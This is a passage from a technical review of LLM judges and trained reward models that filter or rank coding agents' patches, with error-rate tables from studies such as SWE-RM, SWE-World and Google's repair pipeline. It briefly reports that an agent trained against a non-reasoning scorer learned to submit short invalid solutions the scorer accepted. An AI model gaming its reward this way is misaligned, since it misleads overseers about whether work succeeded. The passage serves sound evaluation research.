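The test-level figures are less impressive than they look, because about 85% of the tests passed. A judge that always predicted a pass would have 85% accuracy and an F1 of 92%. Claude almost always predicted a pass, and recognised only about 8% of the failing tests. Yadavally and colleagues then added a rule that counts a prediction as a failure if the test is long and the judge's confidence is 65% or less. This raised the share of failing tests recognised to about 10%.

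The whole-patch results have a similar problem. The test-by-test method has an F1 of 82.1%, compared with 47–50% in the same paper for judges without a reference. This gap is almost no evidence of the value of seeing the tests, because the published precision, recall and accuracy imply that 69% of patches counted as successful for the test-by-test method and 31% for the other judges. Accepting every patch would give an F1 of 82% at the first base rate and 48% at the second.

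The other judges in the paper have the same 31% base rate, so they are a fairer comparison. The judges in the table below all read the patch and the full text of each changed function. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| What the judge saw besides the patch | Precision | Recall | False acceptance | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
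| Issue | 32% | 92% | 90% | 1.0 |
| Issue and written hints on how to solve it | 34% | 88% | 77% | 1.2 |
| All the new tests at once | 32% | 99% | 94% | 1.1 |
| Developers' fix | 47% | 81% | 42% | 1.9 |

When given only the issue, Claude 3 Opus accepted almost every patch. Giving it the developers' fix cut false acceptance by more than half but lowered recall by 11 points. Giving it the tests barely helped, perhaps because the judge still had to predict what the code would do when they ran.

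Even with the fix, the likelihood ratio was only 1.9. GPT-6 Sol reached the same figure in Li's experiment without a reference. The patches were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a newer model can make up for much of what the older one lacked.

Newer models also make better use of tests. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 check an agent's patches for SWE-bench Verified and gave it the fail-to-pass tests. When the model could explore the repository and followed a structured reasoning format, its verdicts matched the real test results 93% of the time. With a single call and no exploration, accuracy was 80–87%. Some of the remaining errors came from assuming what a function did without tracing it.

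Judging with a reference is also hard for a trained model. The trained verifier in *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns the issue and the developers' fix into two to four questions, searches the repository for answers, and then scores the patch. It scored a correct patch above a wrong one 81% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 72% on a multilingual benchmark.

### Combining several ways of judging

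A judge can use a reference in more than one way. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents SWE-Judge, which combines five strategies, all using the small model GPT-4o mini.

| Strategy | What the model does | Needs a reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | Scores the code against the requirement | Optional |
| Rethinking | Checks the reasons behind that score and adjusts it | Only if the first score used one |
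| Equivalence | Compares the code's behaviour with the reference | Yes |
| Test generation | Writes tests from the requirement and the reference, then predicts whether the code passes | Yes |
| Reference analysis | Lists what makes the reference correct, then looks for the same properties in the code | Yes |

SWE-Judge writes tests but does not run them. It has six scoring methods, counting direct assessment with and without a reference as separate methods, which gives 57 possible combinations of two or more. It tries every combination on ten human-labelled examples, picks the one whose scores correlate best with the labels, and averages that combination's scores for each remaining example.

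In Zhou and colleagues' test on 189 patches from program repair tools, SWE-Judge's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with developers' labels. Averaging all the strategies instead of choosing a team of them gave 0.61, and a one-line prompt asking for a correctness score gave 0.35 to 0.39. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.67 between SWE-Judge and individual developers and 0.60 between pairs of developers.

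These results are strong for a small model, but a correlation doesn't measure how many correct patches the judge would discard as a filter. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of the reference from the benefit of combining strategies. For a new bug, only direct assessment and rethinking would work as described, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how well those two do alone on patches.

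### Security fixes and kernel crashes

*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with tests on security patches in Go, JavaScript and Python. The benchmark has 230 vulnerabilities with a working test environment. A patch passes if it stops a known attack and does not break the project's unit tests. Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, read each patch alongside the developers' fix and a description of the vulnerability. Their verdicts agreed with the tests in 76–81% of cases, depending on the judge and on which of three models wrote the patches.

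Wei and colleagues call such a judge a practical substitute where approximate results are enough. But only 19–23% of the patches passed the tests, so a judge that rejected every patch would have matched the test results 77–81% of the time. The error rates, combined here over the three models' patches, can be calculated from the published counts.

| Judge, shown the developers' fix | Precision | Recall | False acceptance | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
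|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 32% | 9% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 46% | 43% | 13% | 3.3 |

Filtering with either judge more than doubles the share of good patches from about 20%. But the judges reject more than half of the patches that pass. When judges assess agents' patches without a reference, they usually do the opposite, accepting most correct patches and many wrong ones.

Some of the patches that the judge wrongly accepted had errors that any compiler would catch. One patch for Grafana, a monitoring tool, built its database connection settings more safely, and the judge accepted it as a fix for the vulnerability. But the patch called functions from a package named `url` that was undefined in that file, so the program did not compile.

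Agreement was higher in a study of Linux kernel crashes, but the judge had a different task. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) gave the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, an agent's patch along with the developer's fix and its accompanying message. The judge decided whether the two patches had exactly the same structure and logic, ignoring variable names. It judged each patch nine times, and the majority verdict was used.

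The researchers checked this judge against manual comparisons of 79 patches. It correctly identified 20 of the 25 equivalent patches and 51 of the 54 non-equivalent ones, for an accuracy of 90%. Gemini 3 Flash was the best of four models on these patches, so its accuracy on new ones may be slightly lower.

The 90% therefore measures how well the judge recognises near-copies of the developer's fix. Huang and colleagues point out that equivalence to that fix is sufficient for a patch to be valid, but not necessary. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74% of the crashes, but only 20% of its patches both stopped the crash and matched the developer's. Huang and colleagues expect the true share of valid patches to lie between these figures. Some of the non-matching patches merely hide the crash, for example by returning early from the function that fails. Others may be sound repairs that take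 a different approach, and a filter based on equivalence would discard them too.

### Correct patches that differ from the reference

Most bugs have more than one good fix, so a judge with a reference can reject a correct patch because it differs from the reference. In Wei and colleagues' study, false rejections typically involved patches that achieved the same security goal with different code. The same mistake may explain why recall fell when Yadavally and colleagues showed their judge the developers' fix. They note that a model and a developer may solve the same issue with changes in different places.

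The effect also appears when only the wording differs. *Veritas* (2026) examined a judge that compares agents' answers with lists of reference claims on 500 tasks unrelated to patches. When the answer repeated the reference word for word, the judge marked every claim as fulfilled on 475 tasks, but it rejected 47 correct paraphrases. On 100 tasks, it also failed answers whose numbers were 4% off, although its instructions allowed differences of up to 5%.

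The prompt can affect whether a judge rejects a correct patch for differing from the reference. A comparison prompt in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) uses a scale of 1 to 5 and reserves the 5 for patches that are functionally equivalent to the reference. A patch that solves the core problem but differs slightly in approach or style gets a 4, so a strict threshold could discard it. Li's prompt for re-examining disputed verdicts states that a candidate that differs from the maintainers' patch may still be correct, but it must fix the behaviour in the issue and satisfy the intent of the tests.

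A list of requirements is another way to use a known fix without expecting patches to copy it. The list can be limited to what any good patch must do, but someone has to check that it doesn't simply describe the known fix.

### Why Google's raters needed a shared rubric

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, tested human-checked rubrics at Google. They first checked whether people agree on which patches are valid. Three of the researchers rated 52 patches for five bugs that Google's sanitizers had found. Each patch had passed the test that exposed its bug. Each rater read the bug report and the developers' fix, then wrote a rubric, a list of what a valid patch must do.

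| Who rated the patches | Rubric | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters | Each used their own | 0.31 |
| The same rater twice | Their own, then another rater's | 0.35–0.49 |
| Two raters | One rater's rubric, shared | 0.53–0.84 |
| Three new raters | Shared rubrics written to a common template | 0.66 |

Raters who used their own rubrics disagreed about the cause of the bug, whether to allow unnecessary changes, and requirements such as code quality. The same rater often reached a different verdict with a different rubric. Raters agreed considerably more when they shared a rubric, but this does not prove that the rubric was right, because two people can consistently apply the same mistaken requirement.

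The common template has a section on the root cause, a checklist, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. One example rubric is for a C++ class with a new member that no constructor initialises. A valid patch must initialise the member, use a particular default value, set it where the member is declared, and make the change in the header file, not the test. The third requirement would rule out a patch that sets the same value in every constructor, even though that patch should also remove the error.

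### How a model and two developers write a rubric

In the main study, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the bug description and the true fix to draft a rubric for each of 50 sanitizer bugs. The method is therefore reference-aware, even though the judge later receives only the bug description, the patch and the rubric. In Google's filtering pipeline, by contrast, a model drafts the fix specification without a known fix.

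One developer edited each draft rubric, and a second confirmed the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, typically altering about 14% of the text. Most edits were deletions. In 31 rubrics, the developers removed unnecessary requirements, such as a rule that changes must be minimal. In ten, they loosened requirements that only a near-copy of the true fix would meet, and in nine they corrected factual errors, such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug.

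Each bug's rubric needs editing only once, and the judge can then apply it to any number of patches. An agent had made 20 attempts at each of the 50 bugs, so 50 edited rubrics covered 1,000 patches. Shi and colleagues did not measure how long the editing took compared with reviewing the patches directly.

### How accurate the judge is with a rubric

To measure the judge's accuracy, three raters labelled 115 of these patches, with at most three per bug. Each patch had passed the test that exposed its bug. The raters all agreed on 81 patches and settled the other 34 by discussion. They called 44 of the 115 valid. The table compares the judge's verdicts with these labels.

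| What the judge saw besides the bug and patch | All 115: precision | All 115: recall | Unanimous 81: precision | Unanimous 81: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited rubric | 65% | 93% | 80% | 94% |
| Unedited draft of the same rubric | 60% | 66% | 74% | 71% |
| Unedited rubric without the template | 51% | 82% | 57% | 83% |
| Developers' fix, no rubric | 56% | 84% | 62% | 89% |

With the edited rubric, the judge kept 41 of the 44 valid patches and 22 of the 71 invalid ones, which gives a false acceptance rate of 31% and a likelihood ratio of 3.0. On the unanimous patches, false acceptance was 17% and the likelihood ratio was 5.4. Those patches are easier to judge because they exclude every patch that people disagreed on. A filter in use would also receive disputed patches, so the results on all 115 are the better guide.

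With the developers' fix as a reference, the judge had a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 on all 115 patches. It accepted 41% of the invalid patches and rejected seven valid ones, compared with three valid ones rejected when it used the edited rubric.

Human editing of the draft rubric raised the judge's recall from 66% to 93% with no loss of precision. With the unedited draft, the judge rejected about a third of the valid patches, which Shi and colleagues attribute to requirements that fitted the true fix too closely. Recall was this low even though the model that drafted the rubric was given the true fix, so systems that use generated rubrics without a human check may also reject many valid patches.

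However, the comparison favours the edited rubric, because the raters used the same rubrics to produce the labels. If a rubric wrongly ruled out a good patch, both the raters and the judge would tend to reject it, and the judge's rejection would be counted as correct. Some of the edited rubric's advantage may therefore come from the judge and raters sharing a rubric, rather than from the judge being more accurate. The raters were also study authors. Labels from people who had never seen the rubrics would be a stronger test, though the first experiment suggests that such people would often disagree with each other.

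The study does not include a judge given only the bug report and the patch, so it cannot show how much a rubric adds to judging without a reference answer. It also covers only sanitizer bugs, most of them in C++, and patches from one agent.

### Patches that pass the test but break the rubric

Shi and colleagues then applied the judge to all 1,000 patches. The test that had exposed the bug passed for 504 of them, and the judge labelled 219 of those (43.5%) invalid. At least one of the 20 attempts passed the test for 96% of the bugs, and the judge labelled at least one passing attempt valid for 80% of the bugs.

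The judge rejected 219 patches, and no one checked them all by hand. If the error rates from the labelled sample held for the whole set, about 13 of the 219 rejected patches would be valid by the raters' standard, and about 100 of the 285 accepted patches would be invalid. The total number of invalid patches would then be around 300, which is higher than the judge's count. This is a rough estimate because the sample included no more than three patches per bug and left out duplicates.

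Many of these patches may still do what the bug report asks. In an analysis of the judge's reasons, 61% of the rejections concerned requirements in the rubric, including coding style, memory management and where to make the change. Another 27% said that the patch did not address the root cause, for example because it silenced the sanitizer's error but left the undefined behaviour in place. The remaining 13% or so involved incomplete fixes or new problems. In five cases, the judge predicted compilation errors in patches that had compiled and passed the test.

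"Invalid" is therefore broader here than "wrong" is in studies that grade patches with hidden tests. It may be closer to a reviewer's judgment, since maintainers also reject some patches that pass every test. But a team that only wants to know whether the bug is gone would discard working patches if it used a rubric with such requirements.

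## Trained scoring models and judges that can run code

A general-purpose model has no special training in judging patches and usually works only from the text in its prompt. To improve on this, some researchers train a model on thousands of attempts with known test results, while others let the judge explore the repository or run code before it decides.

Most of these projects measure best-of-N selection rather than filtering. An agent makes N attempts at an issue, the model scores them, and the highest-scoring attempt becomes the answer. These projects report the share of issues for which that attempt passes the hidden tests.

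### Ranking and filtering

To select the best patch for an issue, a model's scores only need to rank that issue's patches correctly. A filter compares every score with one threshold, so a score has to mean the same thing on every issue. Here is an invented example with two patches per issue.

| Issue | Scores of correct patches | Scores of wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 |
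| C | none | 0.8 and 0.4 |

Selection picks the correct patch for A and for B, but no single threshold separates the correct patches from the wrong ones. A threshold of 0.85 loses B's correct patch, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps it along with two wrong patches. For C, selection returns a wrong patch because it always returns something, whereas a filter could return nothing.

A scorer that recognises easy issues but cannot tell apart two patches for the same issue is useless for selection. It would still raise a filter's precision, because patches for easy issues are more often correct.

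AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5. If the two patches can come from any issues, AUC reflects how well the scores rank patches both within an issue and across issues. If they must come from the same issue, it measures only the ranking within an issue, which is what matters when selecting a patch.

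### How SWE-RM learns to score

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on about 100,000 trajectories from about 170 repositories, compared with 2,636 and 3,321 trajectories for two earlier scorers of this kind. The researchers had agents based on Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 make over 400,000 attempts at tasks from four public collections. They removed incomplete and malformed attempts, and tasks that no attempt had solved, then labelled the rest by running the fail-to-pass tests. Labels based on those tests alone would count a patch as correct if it fixed the bug but broke something else.

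The model reads the whole trajectory and the final patch, and learns to answer YES if the attempt succeeded and NO if it failed. If *l*_y and *l*_n are the log-probabilities that it assigns to the two answers, the score is

*r* = exp(*l*_y) / (exp(*l*_y) + exp(*l*_n)).

SWE-RM has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. It scores attempts without access to tests or the developers' fix, so it is a reference-free judge, although its training labels came from tests. It can read up to 256,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000, only 12.5% of the trajectories fitted, and choosing among attempts was hardly better than taking a single one.

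### Equal at selection, unequal at everything else

Two early versions of the scorer raised the share of resolved issues by almost the same amount when used to select patches. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) show, in the conference version of the paper, how much the two scorers differed in other ways.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
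| Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |

To compute the calibration error, the researchers sort the scores into ten bins. In each bin they take the gap between the average score and the share of attempts that were correct, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of attempts in its bin.

Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest for each issue. Scorer B could rank a correct attempt first about as often as scorer A and still score many wrong attempts on other issues higher than that correct one. Adding the same amount to every score for one issue would leave selection unchanged but could move all of that issue's attempts across a filter's threshold.

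The mix of training examples also affects calibration far more than selection. Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of correct to wrong attempts in the training data and tested the scorers on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the larger of their two Qwen agents. When the ratio went from 2:1 to 1:8, AUC fell only from 0.755 to 0.738 and the selected attempt's success rate from 71.0% to 70.6%, but the calibration error rose from 0.121 to 0.541. This is probably because the scorer learns the base rate of its training data. Only 11% of the attempts in the second mix were correct, while this agent succeeds 67% of the time. A team could remove much of that error without retraining by adjusting the scores for the new base rate, as described earlier.

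Once a scorer has enough training data to select patches well, more data mainly improves the calibration of its scores. Increasing the training set from 25,000 to 100,000 examples improved selection little but cut the calibration error from 0.137 to 0.067. A team that stopped collecting data when selection stopped improving would have a worse filter.

### SWE-RM's results

The table compares SWE-RM with two earlier trained scorers on SWE-bench Verified. Each chose among 32 attempts per issue.

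| Scorer | Smaller agent (51.6% with one attempt): AUC / calibration error / selected attempt correct | Larger agent (67.0% with one attempt): AUC / calibration error / selected attempt correct |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym's scorer | 0.776 / 0.223 / 51.2% | 0.752 / 0.283 / 65.4% |
| DeepSWE's scorer | 0.758 / 0.124 / 53.2% | 0.740 / 0.139 / 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 / 0.051 / 62.0% | 0.768 / 0.047 / 74.6% |

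Selecting patches with SWE-RM adds 10.4 percentage points for the smaller agent and 7.6 for the larger. SWE-Gym's scorer has almost the same AUC as SWE-RM on the smaller agent, but selecting with it is slightly worse than taking a single attempt. So AUC can't replace measuring selection gains either.

Shum and colleagues do not report precision or recall at any threshold. If the scores of correct and wrong patches follow two normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.783 means that a threshold keeping 78% of correct patches also keeps about 37% of wrong ones. That is close to GPT-6 Sol's median in Li's experiment, where the judge had no special training. This comparison is only rough, because the agents and patches differ and real score distributions may look nothing like normal curves.

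### Using the score as a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the better attempts. Every attempt's score affects the training, so scoring for reinforcement learning resembles filtering more than selection does. The agent improved steadily when scorer A provided the reward, but training with scorer B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

For the full experiment, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM's score with test results. An attempt earned 1 plus its score if it passed the tests, its score alone if it failed, and its score minus 0.5 if it never finished. The score helps distinguish between attempts with the same test result. An agent trained this way resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues with one attempt each, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on test results alone.

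On four other benchmarks, training agents on the score without test results worked about as well as training them on tests. On the multilingual version of SWE-bench, for example, agents resolved 33.0% of issues when trained on the score alone, 33.3% when trained on tests alone, and 35.7% when trained on both. When the scorer was trained on only 5,000 examples, agents resolved 21.0%. That scorer had both a lower AUC and worse calibration, so the experiment does not show which caused the drop.

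### Adding generated tests

Model-written tests tend to leave many patches tied, because several candidates pass the same number of them. A trained scorer can break such ties. R2E-Gym (Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses both: an agent writes tests for the issue, the system runs each candidate against them, and a trained model scores the trajectory and patch. In a comparison chart by Shum and colleagues, R2E-Gym's agent rises from 34.4% with one attempt to 51.0% with selection.

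DeepSWE improved both components and combined them in the same way. On the smaller Qwen agent's attempts, DeepSWE's generated tests alone selected a correct patch for 54.6% of issues and its scorer alone did so for 53.2%, compared with 51.6% for a single attempt. Shum and colleagues did not run the combination on those attempts.

These are all selection results. They do not measure how often the tests and the scorer accept the same wrong patches, so we cannot tell from them how much precision a filter would gain by requiring both to accept a patch.

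### SWE-World's simulated test report

A model can also predict test results instead of running the tests. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, trained such a model on about 21,000 attempts with real results, half of them successful. The model reasons through the code, writes a simulated test report, and ends with a 1 if it predicts that every required test will pass and a 0 otherwise. To rank candidate patches, the system runs the model three times on each and averages the results.

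With eight candidates per issue, this raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier trained scorers, choosing among candidates from the same agent, reached 59.4% and 59.6%.

The comparison is uneven because SWE-World's scorer receives the developers' fix and the hidden tests. It also receives an analysis of the bug that another model wrote with access to both. The scorer is therefore a reference-aware judge, and the 13-point gain does not show what selection could achieve on a new bug.

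Sun, Song and colleagues do report precision and recall for single verdicts. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, which imply that about 55% of the attempts were correct.

| Model predicting the test result | Precision | Recall | False acceptance | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-World, 32 billion parameters | 78% | 77% | 27% | 2.9 |
| SWE-World, 72 billion parameters | 78% | 81% | 27% | 2.9 |
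| GLM-4.7, untrained for this task | 76% | 84% | 31% | 2.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1, untrained for this task | 71% | 89% | 44% | 2.0 |

Even when given the fix and the tests, the trained models accept more than a quarter of wrong patches. Training also made them stricter than the general-purpose models, which lowered both recall and false acceptance.

Agents can learn to exploit these mistakes. When a version of the scorer that gave no reasoning provided the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent began submitting short, invalid solutions that the scorer accepted. This did not happen with the version that reasons before scoring.

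### Rubrics from agents that explore the repository

An agent can study the codebase before a model judges a patch. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a checklist for the issue, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marks the items that a patch satisfies, and the score is the satisfied items' share of the total weight. Neither model receives the hidden tests or the developers' fix.

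| How the system chose among 16 attempts | Qwen3-32B's attempts | Qwen3-Coder-30B's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5 scoring each patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric adds about four points to direct judging and outperforms tests written by the same agent. Across all issues, its AUC for Qwen3-32B's attempts is 0.886, which is higher than SWE-RM's figures but measured on a weaker agent's patches. The results do not include recall at a chosen threshold. This is a particular concern for rubrics because a judge using Google's unedited ones rejected a third of valid patches. In the paper's analysis of patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 rated 54% of the failed checklist items as useful, such as those identifying a missed root cause, and 46% as of little use, often because they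 required one particular fix.

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, changed the instructions for writing rubrics so that any correct implementation should be able to satisfy every item. They tested the rubrics on 7,291 patches from 15 systems. The AUC within an issue averaged 0.826 over the 400 issues that had both correct and wrong patches. Writing a rubric cost about $0.25 and judging a patch about half a cent. The only information the rubric writer received about the developers' fix was its length in lines, which set the approximate number of items.

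They warn that raw scores are comparable only between patches judged with the same rubric. A score of 0.8 means a patch satisfies 80% of the weighted items in the rubric for its issue, and another issue's rubric may be easier or harder. The method therefore works better for ranking patches for one issue than for applying a single threshold to all issues.

Gerek and colleagues also ranked the 15 systems using only the scores of failed patches. The order almost matched the order by resolve rate, with a rank correlation of 0.968. They see this as evidence that the rubric measures partial success. It also suggests that a filter with a fixed threshold would accept more wrong patches from stronger agents, as Li found with simpler judges.

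Other researchers ask the judge to set out its argument in a fixed form. *Agentic Code Reasoning* uses a template with explicit premises, a trace of the code for each test, and a conclusion. Its main task is to decide whether two patches would give the same test results, so its accuracy is mostly evidence about comparing patches. In *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), ordinary code, rather than the model, makes the final decision by checking whether the evidence meets set rules. A positive finding backed by a concrete observation counts only if the software can reproduce that observation.

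### Agent-as-a-Verifier

Scores can be too close together to be useful. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined LLM-as-a-Verifier, which scores recorded agent runs by comparing them in pairs. They used 180 runs, five from each of 36 command-line tasks where some runs had passed and others had failed. 139 of the scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55, and on 14 tasks the top two runs were less than 0.02 apart. A filter with a threshold near 0.5 would depend on equally small differences.

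Their alternative replaces the score with a verdict based on checks. One model call lists the claims in the agent's work. Another derives the requirements from the task description without seeing the agent's account, so the agent cannot redefine success. Further calls challenge the requirements, propose checks, run them in a copy of the finished environment, and review the evidence. Ordinary code then combines the results into one of five verdicts: verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted. A crashed or missing check never counts in the agent's favour.

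With the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the new method chose a passing run on 30 of the 36 tasks, and LLM-as-a-Verifier did so on 24. However, a task counted as a success if any run tied for first place had passed. This rule may favour the new method, because its five verdict levels are more likely to produce ties than fine-grained scores. The tasks also come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, not from issue repair.

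In two of the six failures, the system verified a failing run because it had checked the result against the agent's own output. In two others, it refuted the only passing run because it read a requirement too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks. A team could use the method as a filter by keeping only verified runs, but the paper does not report what share of passing runs are verified. Checking one run takes tens of minutes.

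Running code can expose mistakes that a benchmark's tests miss. One task was to write a fast routine that computes the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and its eigenvector. A submitted solution passed the official tests, but the verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the answer failed the condition stated in the task.

### The SWE-Gym audit

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong patches among those that had passed their tests. The patches were for tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built the same way as SWE-bench. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each judged 1,854 passing patches as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Both models were given the issue, the relevant code and the patch, but not the tests or the developers' fix.

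A model that labelled a patch incorrect also had to write a script exposing the mistake. The researchers ran the script on the original code, the developers' version and the patched version. They counted the objection as confirmed only if the first two gave the same output and the patched version gave a different one, which meant the patch had changed behaviour it should have preserved. One patch to pandas, a Python data library, passed every test but ignored an argument called `into`. Like Jin and Chen's Fix-guided Verification Filter, this procedure runs code to check the model's objection.

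| Patches labelled incorrect | Number | Share of all 1,854 |
|---|---|---|
| By GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,088 | 59% |
| By Claude Opus 5.5 | 705 | 38% |
| By both | 656 | 35% |
| By both, and confirmed by a script | 484 | 26% |

GPT was much stricter than Claude, which rarely objected to a patch that GPT accepted. If the 484 patches confirmed as wrong were the only wrong ones, GPT alone would have rejected 44% of the correct patches, Claude alone 16%, and a rule requiring both to object 13%. The true rates are probably lower, because the scripts detect only regressions and miss incomplete fixes. The audit does not measure recall directly, because over a third of the patches were neither confirmed as wrong nor labelled correct by both models.

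Confirmation by a script is not conclusive either. Two of the researchers, without knowing the verdicts, reviewed 15 patches that scripts had confirmed as incorrect. One judged 10 of them incorrect, and the other judged 12 incorrect. Of 15 patches that the models had labelled correct, each reviewer judged one incorrect.

The audit is also relevant to trained scorers because SWE-RM's training data came partly from SWE-Gym. Zhang and colleagues concluded that 55% of the tasks they judged had a test that rejects some correct fixes. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no attempt had solved, but in one of the audit's training sets this step would have removed only 40% of the tasks with such tests. A scorer trained on the remaining labels may learn to reject some correct patches and accept some wrong ones.

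A team could use the two models' labels on a new bug, but not the full confirmation step, which needs the developers' fix.

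## Filters in company repair systems

Google and Meta have each published results for LLM judges that filter an agent's patches before employees review them. From their reports, one can calculate how many wrong patches each judge kept and how many good ones it rejected. Later reports from Google, Meta and Spotify describe filters in daily use, but none gives both error rates.

### Skipping bugs before the agent starts

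Google's first filter runs before the agent writes a patch. Cambronero and colleagues give Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model than the judge, the title and description of a human-reported bug and the agent's list of tools and 25-step limit. The model must answer "success" or "failure", and the system skips the bug if the probability the model gave to "success" is below 0.5. To limit the computation this step needs, the model cannot look at the code.

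A second version of the prompt adds five guidelines, which the researchers wrote after reading 50 other bug reports. Under these guidelines, a promising report describes the problem and the required change clearly, points to the code at fault, suggests a small local fix, explains how to reproduce the problem, and contains everything the agent needs. Reports that passed this filter averaged 1,239 characters, compared with 772 for the others.

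Of the 20 attempts at each of the 174 human-reported bugs, 11.3% passed the hidden test. Among the bugs the filter kept, the success rate was 16.8% without the guidelines and 21.1% with them.

The filter also skips many bugs that the agent could have fixed. At least one attempt succeeded for 47 of the 174 bugs. The published rates imply that the filter kept 17 of those 47 and 21 of the other 127, so it skipped 64% of the fixable bugs. The loss is slightly smaller when counted in attempts, with about 160 of the agent's 393 successful attempts on bugs that the filter kept, because it tended to keep easier bugs. In return, Google avoids running 78% of the attempts.

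### From build checks to a verdict

Patches for the remaining bugs go through the build and test checks described earlier. The test checks run only tests that depend directly on the changed files, because a change in Google's single repository can indirectly affect very many tests. If the bug came with a reproduction test, the patch has to pass that test instead.

Of the patches that pass these checks, 19% are correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafts the fix specification and judges each patch against it. The specification prompt requires properties specific to the bug and rules out general advice. The model's only code input at this stage comes from the files the agent chose to edit, so a good specification depends on the agent having found the right place.

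One bug shows how a specification can help. A program crashed because it tried to fetch data for an empty list of tasks. The specification required that the fetch run only if the list has entries, that the program otherwise report success with no tasks, and that the existing check for empty input stay. The last requirement rules out the kind of fix in CodeStory's SymPy patch, which disabled a check. The agent's patch met all three requirements, and the judge accepted it with a confidence score of 0.65.

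To test the value of the specification, Cambronero and colleagues compared this judge with the variant that reads the agent's trajectory instead.

| Judge | False acceptance, as reported | False acceptance among patches that reach the judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory, no specification | 64% | 93% | about 100% | 20% |
| Patch and specification | 28% | 42% | 76% | 30% |

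The rates in the second column are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper's appendix. The reported rates are lower, probably because they also count wrong patches that the build and test checks had already removed. The second column is therefore the better measure of the model's own accuracy.

Without the specification, the judge accepted almost everything, and an acceptance had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. With the specification, the ratio was 1.8, close to GPT-6 Sol's median of 1.9 in Li's experiment. The judge without the specification also read the trajectory, the agent's own account of its work, which is longer than the closing messages Li tested and may be more persuasive. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of the specification from the harm of the trajectory.

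### What a stricter cut-off gains and loses

A team can use the judge's verdict alone or keep only the patches with the highest scores. The table compares these options on the human-reported bugs. Filtered success@1 is the chance that a random kept patch is correct, averaged over bugs with at least one kept patch. (Pass & validation)@1 is the chance that a random attempt is correct and kept.

| Filter | Filtered success@1 | Fall in (pass & validation)@1 | Correct patches kept, averaged over bugs |
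|---|---|---|---|
| Build and test checks only | 14% | – | – |
| Judge's verdict | 16% | 2 points | 54% |
| Top quarter of scores | 21% | 4 points | 36% |
| Top tenth of scores | 29% | 7 points | 16% |

Filtering on the verdict alone barely improves the patches a reviewer sees. Keeping only the top tenth doubles the success rate but discards many of the agent's successes. If the 7-point fall starts from the unfiltered rate of 11%, the system loses about six in ten of them.

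The judge keeps 76% of all correct patches, but only 54% when the rate is averaged over bugs. Easy bugs contribute many correct patches to the overall figure, while the average gives every bug the same weight. The gap suggests that the judge more often rejects correct patches for bugs that the agent rarely solves. Those are the worst patches to lose, because there may be no other correct patch for the bug. Some of the gap could also come from correct patches that failed the build and test checks.

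The judge without a specification is more useful when the team ranks patches by its scores. Its verdict does not improve on the 14% from build and test checks, but keeping its top quarter of patches gives 16% and keeping its top tenth gives 22%. At these cut-offs, it accepts 15% and 6% of wrong patches, compared with 13% and 4% for the judge with a specification. These rates must be similar because both judges keep the same share of patches and most patches are wrong.

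### When the specification is wrong

A mistaken or vague specification can lead the judge to accept a wrong patch. In one case, a payment form showed whole amounts with needless decimals after a customer applied reward points. The developers made the format an option and changed only the places that needed it, but the agent changed a setting that affects every amount the function displays. The specification named the right function but did not limit the change to the affected cases. The judge accepted the patch with a score of 0.63, in the top tenth.

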